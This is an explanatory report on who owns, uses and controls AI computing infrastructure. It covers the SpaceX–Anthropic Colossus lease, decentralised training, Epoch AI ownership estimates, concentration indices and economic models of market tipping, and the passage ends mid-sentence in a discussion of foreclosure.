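# Concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure, and whether distributed computing and shared governance can counter it

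## The question and the terms it needs

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. A few companies own most of those chips and buildings. Critics argue that this gives the owners a say over what everybody else can build, study and sell with AI. In response, some engineers have developed ways to train and run AI models on machines that belong to many different people. Governments and campaigners have mostly turned to institutional measures instead, such as public computing programmes, cooperatives, shared pools of data and competition rules. Judging whether any of these efforts moves power away from the large owners requires both evidence and a definition of power, because owning a machine, using it and deciding what happens on it are different things, often done by different people.

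### How a model is made and run

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model text, chips compute the error in its predictions, and the training program adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After training on trillions of words, the model can answer questions and write code. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the total grows with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of passes over it.

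Engineers use the term inference for running a trained model to answer a user's question. The model's numbers stay fixed while the chips use them to compute the answer. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a training run, but there are an enormous number of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went into running models rather than training them. They cited a 2021 estimate that inference made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. That figure is dated, but it explains why ownership of the infrastructure still matters after a model has been trained.

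Neither job suits ordinary computers, at least for large models. The work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) or similar AI chip does thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so many chips each hold a piece and pass intermediate results back and forth at every step. In training, the chips must also synchronize each round of changes to the parameters. This traffic needs short, very fast connections, so developers pack the chips together in buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems.

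Compute is also easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are files or ideas, and anyone who has a copy can make another. But a chip working for one user cannot work for another at the same time, and whoever controls the data center can deny users access. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability, and it is one of their reasons for thinking that governments could steer AI through its hardware. It also lets private owners decide who can use their compute.

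Chips are only the bottom of a longer supply chain. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divide it into five layers:

- chips, including the fast memory that feeds them;
- infrastructure, meaning data centres and the cloud services that rent them out;
- data, and the tools for collecting and preparing it;
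- models, which other firms can adapt to many tasks;
- applications, the products that people actually open and use.

Some firms keep to one layer, as TSMC does in chip manufacturing and SK Hynix does in memory. Others work in several, which economists call vertical integration. Frost and colleagues used a language model to read the annual filings of the largest listed American AI firms, and found that each sold into about two layers in the early 2000s and three or four by 2020–24. Vertical integration can lower costs, and it can also lead a firm to supply its own competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models but are not major sellers of chips or cloud services, so they buy from companies such as Google that train rival models.

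### Ownership, use and control

Ownership means title to the hardware. Use means running work on it. Control means deciding who can use the hardware, at what price, for what purposes, and when their work stops. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper about regions that depend on computing they don't run themselves, treats control similarly, as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them.

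One deal shows how ownership, use and control can be separated. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and soon added capacity at a sister site, Colossus II. SpaceX is the owner and Anthropic is the user, but who has control depends on their contract, which they have already rewritten.

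*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told investors. In June, SpaceX described payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, under terms that let either side leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. In October, Anthropic described a larger commitment of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Neither side can now cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After those dates, the 90-day exit applies again. Anthropic therefore has firm use of the machines for a few months, and then for 90 days at a time.

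Musk wrote that SpaceX requested the short lease because, if compute became very scarce, the company "might need it back at some point" (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). He also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and Fortune (2026) left open whether the contract does. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. It told investors in its stock-market filing that it was training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while renting out capacity there (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

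The exit clause gives SpaceX, as owner of the machines, power over Anthropic that rises and falls with the market for compute. In November 2026 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same machines back at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to pay. His argument appears in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. Musk replied that the clause cuts both ways, since SpaceX's income falls if compute becomes plentiful and cheap. Both are right about the mechanism. SpaceX itself told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other takers for the capacity, given the shortage, which favours Palihapitiya's reading for as long as the shortage lasts. But a single customer, whom press reports identify as Anthropic, brought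 in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so SpaceX would not cancel lightly.

A tenant can protect itself by renting from several owners. Anthropic has committed $475 billion or more to future cloud computing, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The commitments are spread over Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller suppliers, so no single supplier can shut Anthropic down. But Anthropic owes much of that money even if its customers use its models very little. A tenant can also become an owner. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres.

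### Many sites and many owners

Training a model in several places at once may do nothing to spread power. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue that policy debates confuse two different practices. In distributed training, one company trains one model across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many independent owners and usually communicate over the internet. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, this way, with contributors on different continents.

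The basic method is the same. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically merge what their copies have learned. Newer methods let them merge far less often, in some cases cutting communication by a factor of about 500, so the sites can use slower, longer connections.

Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to reinforce the leading companies' dominance because it helps them get around limits on electricity supply. The largest training runs in 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts put them at 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one building. By linking several smaller sites, a hyperscaler (one of the largest data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) can keep growing without giving up any ownership or answering to anyone new.

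Owning several data centres doesn't make them work as one, though. SpaceX ran into mismatched chips and delays on the connections when it tried to join Colossus 1 to its other sites, and rented the building to Anthropic instead (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg).

Most people who work on decentralised training hope to pool enough independently owned hardware to train models that the contributors own together, as a counterweight to the hyperscalers. Kryś and colleagues' definition also requires that no central body coordinate the work, and they found that no training system fully met it as of July 2025. It is better to distinguish coordination from ownership, because a hundred people can lend their machines to a run in which one startup picks the model, chooses the data and decides who may join.

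The same gap exists in networks that run models. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) splits decentralisation into four powers: owning the compute, keeping the record of who did what, judging whether the work was done properly, and releasing payment. It proposes handing them over one at a time. In the first stage, independent owners supply GPUs while one operator admits the machines, sends out the jobs and is responsible for delivery and payment, so ownership is almost the only power that has been distributed. A network called BeeNet is an early example of this stage.

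### Who should decide

The contract between SpaceX and Anthropic may seem an odd way to decide who is allowed to run a frontier model, which raises the question of who else should decide. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the answers by who holds the right to decide.

In the market answer, chips, data and models are private property, and owners and customers set terms by contract. The Colossus lease is a pure example. Defenders can point to its speed and to customers' freedom to switch suppliers when another is available.

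In the state answer, a public authority sets rules that bind the owners, as the European Union does in its AI Act. A state can also buy compute and allocate it to universities or small companies, an arrangement known as public compute. Garrido-Merchán counts public compute as a form of commons, but he rates it weak on letting its users change the rules, which by his own criterion puts it nearer to the state. The standing worry is that a government can concentrate power too, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to surveillance and automated administration as ways this could happen.

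In the commons answer, a defined community jointly holds the resource and makes its own rules for access, contribution and benefit. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed for generations. A commons, as Ostrom defines it, differs from open access, where anyone can take the resource and nobody makes rules. The distinction matters for open-weight models because anyone can download their trained parameters, but users get no vote on what the developer trains next. Garrido-Merchán concedes that a commons is hardest to sustain at the compute layer, because an owner can easily meter compute and refuse access to it.

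### The test, and the two claims in dispute

A proposed remedy can change who owns the hardware, who can use it, or who sets the terms on which it runs. Most proposals change only one of these. When a government gives researchers credits for commercial cloud services, more people can use the machines, but the same firms own them. Sastry and colleagues warn that such credits can reinforce the power of the largest providers. A hyperscaler that trains across five sites instead of one changes none of the three. A cooperative that buys its own chips and gives each member a vote changes all three for its members, but it may own only a few dozen chips, so the size of a change needs to be assessed separately from its kind.

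Most of these proposals rest on the claim that ownership of infrastructure centralises power over AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, describing infrastructure as a gatekeeping layer that determines what people can build, who can build it and under what conditions they can deploy it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. Meanwhile, researchers outside the companies lose the means to check what the companies say about their systems. However, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the frontier largely on other companies' machines, and Frost and colleagues describe the giants as competing fiercely with one another. The dispute is over whether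 owners can use their position to set terms that others can't escape, which can't be determined from their share of chips alone.

The rival claim is that good design, whether technical or institutional, can offset the concentration. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller actors can train capable models if developers can break training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle. The institutional approach needs no such breakthrough, since it keeps the large data centres and changes the rules of access to them. Kryś and colleagues point out a difficulty for the technical approach, which is that hyperscalers can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects invent and apply it to far more chips. Garrido-Merchán warns that, under either approach, sharing one layer achieves little while the others stay closed, as when a company trains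 an open model on undisclosed data and serves it from private data centres.

Much also depends on what "offset" means. One standard is matching the best models of the largest companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* sets a lower standard, at least for universities and public-interest researchers: enough capacity to test the companies' claims and develop alternatives without depending on those companies.

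## Measurements of who owns and who uses AI computing power

### Estimating ownership from chip sales

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they hold, so the best public estimates start with data from the sellers. The most detailed set is in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's hardware, money and models. Epoch AI uses chip vendors' reported revenue and estimated prices to work out how many chips of each type the vendors sold, then assigns those chips to buyers.

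Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium, so Epoch AI assigns those chips to them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company sells to almost everybody, often through server manufacturers. Nvidia tells investors that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Keeping that figure for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's budget shrank during an AI spending boom, so Epoch raised it to 13%. The published numbers are medians from many runs of a model in which the uncertain inputs vary at random.

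Epoch AI counts different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By its count, the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which TPUs made up almost 4 million. Meta had about a tenth of the world total.

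These shares are less certain than they appear. Epoch AI first reported that the hyperscalers' share rose from about 60% to about two-thirds. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other owners" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI (2026)). Taking 5% off the total raises a two-thirds share to about 70%, so this error would account for most of the difference between the two versions. Both versions show the hyperscalers' share rising.

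Some other gaps cannot be closed soon. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the "other" owners, which include smaller AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, ordinary businesses, national laboratories and the government-backed projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Those projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them. Epoch AI also uses "ownership" informally, so when a technology company shares a data centre with outside investors, Epoch may credit all of the chips to the technology company. The totals count chips sold, including some that had not yet been installed.

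H100-equivalents also measure only peak speed, leaving out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for running models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared growth in raw compute (2.6 times) with growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. An owner with newer chips may therefore hold more of the useful capacity than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

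Epoch AI's data on ownership shares run through the end of 2025, and its figures for 2026 cover sales instead. *AI chips* lists TPU shipments of 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter and more than half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of these TPUs may belong to other companies, because Broadcom, which supplies them, had planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

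### Who uses the machines

AI developers can use large amounts of compute without owning it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. Epoch assumed that the chips inside matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and converted the power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Vendors had sold about 20 million worldwide. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI had 11% of them. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the 1.7 million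 figure by dividing OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending by market rental prices, which gives 1.64 million.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
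| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million operating chips. If a longer installation delay meant that only 12 million chips were operating, the share would be about half, but the delay would also lower the Google and Meta figures, since Epoch derives those from chips their parent companies bought. Epoch concludes that the five together probably used less than half.

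The interval for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is wide because Google doesn't disclose how much compute the laboratory gets. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, which comes to about 1.6 million. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, may therefore have given DeepMind less compute than OpenAI rented. The Anthropic estimate relies on an OpenAI memo to investors about Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch widens the range to allow for bias.

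Epoch AI doesn't fully account for how everyone else used the other half. Likely uses include work by smaller model developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use a good deal; industry analysts thought they took half or more of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only the largest American developers, so its developer estimates also leave out Chinese companies.

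The spread of use may not last. Epoch gives an illustration in which two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third annually:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The formula puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of compute at 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to 40% and 80%. Its starting point is roughly right, since the two companies together had about 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. But the formula passes 100% in the sixth year. Before then, the companies would have no more of other people's compute to take over, and could grow only as fast as the chip industry. To keep up fourfold growth after that, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

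Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the shift sooner, with Anthropic and OpenAI controlling most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, as reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, so the new capacity would soon exceed everything installed earlier. Although the headline describes this compute as belonging to the two companies, both still rent most of what they use.

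### What renting commits a developer to

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Kahn found $475 billion or more in future cloud commitments in Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic would take about twelve years to spend that much at the third-quarter rate, or about two if its spending kept quadrupling every year. The commitments therefore make sense only if the company expects to keep growing very fast.

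The largest developers plan to spend far more on building than they earn in profit, and lenders and investors have so far been willing to finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as its test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

Owners that rent computing power to AI developers also share in the revenue from the developers' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and also gives the cloud companies part of the revenue, reportedly $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. Microsoft, by contrast, paid for the machines that served OpenAI's models to its customers and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue, until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026 and OpenAI's share ended. Epoch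 leaves those machines out of OpenAI's compute total because OpenAI may be unable to move them to other work, such as research.

Large tenants also have market power. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Universities looking for chips that spring were competing with these two companies, which own hardly any chips themselves. The distinction between owners and tenants may also be getting less clear. Klein (2026) describes the laboratories as "becoming hyperscalers" in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*.

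### Comparing chips, cloud and models

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with 25% each give an index of 4 × 625 = 2,500. A market where one firm has 70% and three have 10% each scores higher, at 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is four in the first market and 1.9 in the second.

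Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints, calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain:

| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | use on one routing platform | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | revenue | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | supply | about 57% | 4,174 |
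| Advanced chip packaging | supply | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | supply | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no full index for finished AI chips but estimates that one firm supplies about 86% of them. That share alone would contribute about 7,400 to the index. Epoch, which counts computing power and includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That share, about 65%, would contribute about 4,200. Either figure puts the chip layer far over the threshold.

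Ownership of the chips, by contrast, is not highly concentrated by the regulators' standard, even though five firms hold 71% of the world's AI compute. In a concentration index for owners, Google's quarter of the world total adds 625 points and Meta's tenth adds 100. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 36%, which adds roughly 430 to 750 points depending on how they split it. The total is between about 1,150 and 1,500, plus a little for the smaller owners.

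That result depends on treating all the chips as one market, but customers can't rent all of them. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, and about half of Google's AI compute was used for Google's own work. A developer that needs a hundred thousand connected chips next spring has fewer sellers to choose from than the index implies. Akimitsu reports a related warning from competition economists that a high index doesn't prove market power, since an efficient firm can win a large share fairly. Market power depends on whether customers have other sellers to turn to.

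The index for models is low partly because the data come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards software developers' requests to models from many companies. It attracts people who shop around, and it doesn't capture use of OpenAI's own products, which have roughly one billion users. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, yet Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of that gap exists because prices are low and other companies can host open-weight models themselves, but OpenRouter's data still don't represent the whole market well.

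Still, some of the competition among models is real. A new developer can rent chips, copy published methods and offer its model through the same platforms as everyone else, and customers can often switch models by changing a line of code. Entering advanced chipmaking is harder, because a new maker needs chip-printing machines that only ASML sells and packaging that comes almost entirely from TSMC.

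OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, but both rent computing power from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. A concentration index for AI model developers treats the two as independent rivals, and its value would be the same even if one company owned every data centre they used.

### The same companies in several layers

An index for a single layer also doesn't show which companies operate in more than one. Frost and colleagues, who traced the spread of large American AI firms into more layers, also measured how active these firms are as investors and buyers. They sorted deals by the target company's layer, then calculated the listed giants' share of all deals by AI producers. In the most recent period, the giants took part in nearly 70% of deals for model companies, compared with 33% in applications, 32% in infrastructure, about 30% in data tools and 15% in chips and other computing hardware.

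So the giants are most active as dealmakers in the layer that scores lowest on the Herfindahl index. Model companies may compete hard for customers while depending on the same few firms for money and computing power. The deal shares don't show how much influence the giants gain from this, because a count of deals leaves out the size of each stake and any voting rights or contract terms that came with it.

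The giants' size also makes their choices matter outside AI. Frost and colleagues found that the giants accounted for 21% of capital spending by listed non-financial companies in the United States in 2024.

### Distribution by country

The United States dominates every measure of the hardware, but the Chinese figure depends on what one counts. By ownership, Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. By location, 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The location estimates come from customs records and domestic production, and include the chips China makes itself. (The American 72% has nothing to do with the hyperscalers' 71%, since those companies also build data centres abroad.)

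The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI now estimates separately. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally permit these rentals, with limits on who the customer is and what the computing power is used for. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its numbers for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because little information is public.

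These corrections would have to be enormous to close the gap in hardware, yet the gap in models is much smaller. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. The count does not measure which models were best or how heavily people used them. But China released nearly half of the models with perhaps a tenth of the hardware, which suggests that a share of compute does not translate directly into a share of AI.

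Companies and countries that own very little compute can also have a great deal of leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that almost all of the world's AI computing power depends on one chip manufacturer in Taiwan. China produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in 2024.

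Akimitsu shows why the danger in such cases is a supply cut-off, not a high price. A 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the total cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would make the chip 0.1% more expensive. But a chipmaker that can't get any gallium can't make the chips that need it, whatever it is willing to pay.

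A company that leases out computing power can also have more influence than its share suggests. SpaceX's AI business had about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google had about eight times as much. But the exit clause in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic gives it leverage over a leading developer. Finding out whether Google has similar leverage over its own tenants would require reading the contracts.

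## Economic models of why ownership concentrates and what remedies would do

Economists build models to explain why a few firms end up with most of a market, or to predict how those firms would respond to a remedy, because market shares only show who holds what at one date. These models are sets of equations for what each firm can choose and what it earns. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, two recent economic models of AI assume a single supplier, although business customers can buy access to leading AI models from at least three.

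### Why one large firm can be cheaper than two

Training an AI model costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion people go on to use it, while every answer adds a small serving cost. If training costs *F*, serving one unit costs *c* and the firm sells *q* units, then:

average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each unit, such as a month's subscription, costs $2. At 100 million units, training adds $10 per unit, so the average cost is $12. At one billion units, training adds $1 per unit, so the average cost is $3. A newcomer selling 100 million units against a leader's one billion would therefore have to charge four times the leader's average cost to break even.

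Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and each unit of output costs another $2. By this definition, a market of any size is then a natural monopoly, because a second firm has to pay for its own training run. If two firms split a market of one billion units, the average cost rises from $3 to $4. But the extra cost per unit shrinks as the market grows. At 100 billion units it is one cent, which customers would probably pay happily to have a choice. Frost and colleagues point out that governments that build national AI systems face a similar trade-off, because they gain resilience but pay the fixed costs again.

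The result also depends on the serving cost staying at $2. A firm that outgrows its chips or power supply pays more for each further unit, and once that extra cost exceeds the saving on training, two firms are cheaper than one. And if programmers prefer one model and novelists another, a single supplier would save money only by giving some people a model they like less.

To survive, each firm has to earn enough above its serving costs to pay for training. The number of firms that can do this may differ from the number that would minimize total costs. If customers together pay $4 billion more than it costs to serve them, and training costs each firm $1 billion, the market can support at most four firms. If training then rises to $10 billion per firm and the total margin rises only to $20 billion, the market can support at most two.

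Whoever trains a model bears the training cost, whether they rent the machines or own them. So this arithmetic better explains why there might be few frontier developers than why five companies own most of the chips. Frost and colleagues argue that unit costs can also fall with scale in the other layers, but they don't estimate by how much.

### Will the market for models tip?

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) bases its account of AI markets on this cost structure. It cites an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Spending on frontier training had been roughly tripling every year. A developer can also use one model to edit text, plan holidays and check code, which spreads the fixed cost over many products (economists call this economies of scope). Rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market can support,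 while market growth increases it. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many platform companies entered, lost money for years and disappeared, and the few survivors then earned monopoly profits. A market "tips" like this when being ahead helps a company get further ahead. Besides economies of scale and scope, platforms benefited from network effects, meaning that each user makes the service more valuable to the others. Those effects are weak for AI models, since a chatbot doesn't give people better answers just because their friends use it. Platforms also improved by learning from their users' data. AI developers do this too, but user data isn't the main source of better models, and Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that laggards can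 catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the last. Inertia matters in both industries because people tend to stay with what they already use.

AI has another force toward concentration that platforms lacked, because a laboratory with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader pulls further ahead with each new model, and in the extreme case nobody catches up.

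Evidence from 2024, however, suggested that competition was increasing. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers, OpenAI's top model would beat the top model from the fifth-ranked laboratory only 57% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months. xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months.

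Many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. In the example above, that price would be $2, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Prices that low can last only if investors keep covering the cost of training, which they do mainly because they expect higher profits later. A price war benefits customers while it lasts, but a market that later tips would also look like this in its early years.

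The leader has changed since then. Besanson (2026) reports in *The Inference Bottleneck* that by April 2026 Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through programming interfaces, up from about 12% in 2023. OpenAI had 25% and Google 20%. This is evidence against a simple first-mover advantage, but the three companies together still had 77%. xAI's rise is also weaker evidence than it seemed that new companies can enter the market freely. Korinek and Vipra said it showed what was possible for someone willing to spend enough money, and xAI is no longer independent. Several smaller developers gave up their independence in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising investment requirements drove such deals.

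### Industries that start crowded and end concentrated

Beraja and Buera (2026), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, present a general model of how an industry with many firms becomes concentrated. Every firm enters small, with high costs. At random moments, a small firm discovers how to produce at scale and becomes large. Each new large firm takes business from the remaining small firms, which begin to quit. Some stay, hoping others will quit first. Eventually only a few large firms remain.

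How sharply this happens depends on the cost gap between small and large firms. If the gap is huge, small firms earn almost nothing from current sales and enter only for the chance to become large. Many enter, and all the small ones leave together once the market has no room for more large firms. If there is no gap, the number of firms stays about the same throughout.

In the model, the best time to subsidise small challengers depends on the size of the cost gap. If the gap is huge, a government can leave a young industry alone and promise subsidies if the industry later becomes too concentrated. Early subsidies would achieve nothing, because many firms are already entering in the hope of later profits. If the gap is small, firms depend on current profits from the start, so support has to start early too. Beraja and Buera also show that concentration isn't always a mistake, because in some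 cases subsidies can't improve on the number of firms that survive without them.

To see which case fits AI, Beraja and Buera compared firm sizes in 155 digital and AI industries in the United States, using data on companies funded by venture capital. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The figure for American carmakers was 33 when their number peaked, before most of them disappeared. They conclude that governments can wait longer with AI than they could have with cars. The comparison is rough, because the model's result depends on differences in cost, whereas the data measure differences in size. The data may also leave out laboratories inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind.

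Korinek and Vipra give the opposite advice. They want regulators to act early, by widening access to training data, making it easier to switch models and scrutinising partnerships, because competition authorities waited too long with the platforms. The disagreement is about whether a late remedy would still work. In Beraja and Buera's model, a small firm can always enter and always has the same chance of a breakthrough. If the leading laboratory's own models speed up its research, a challenger that arrives late has a much worse chance, and a subsidy might never close the gap. The promise of later subsidies also has to be believable. When the best policy calls for very large subsidies, the government has a reason to break that promise once the industry has concentrated, so it has to start subsidising earlier.

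In the basic model, small firms don't buy anything from large ones. AI developers that rent compute from Google or Amazon do, so their situation is closer to an extension of the model in which a large firm can block small ones at little cost. Ownership of compute matters most in this extension, where the first firm to become large drives out all the others. If antitrust law can't stop it, the government has to stand ready to support challengers from the moment that firm becomes large. The threat of support may be enough, since a large firm gains nothing from blocking rivals that the government will rescue.

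### When a supplier competes with its customers

Vertical integration, which combines supplier and customer in one company, can lower prices. If a model developer and an application maker each add a profit margin, the user pays both. A single owner has reason to charge less, because a lower final price sells more of both products. Korinek and Vipra count this among the benefits of integration, along with closer control over quality. They also warn of foreclosure, in which a company that supplies its own competitors may use its control of an essential input to weaken them. Their main example in 2024 was Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. OpenAI now also rents computing from several other companies, and Microsoft has added Anthropic's Claude to its Copilot products.

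Besanson's model sets out when foreclosure would pay. One provider sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. Several rival developers build applications on the same AI model. The provider chooses an access fee and the quality of service for each application, including its speed, reliability and features. Rivals then decide whether to enter, how much effort to put into their products and what to charge, and users pick an application. The quality that users experience is a weighted average:

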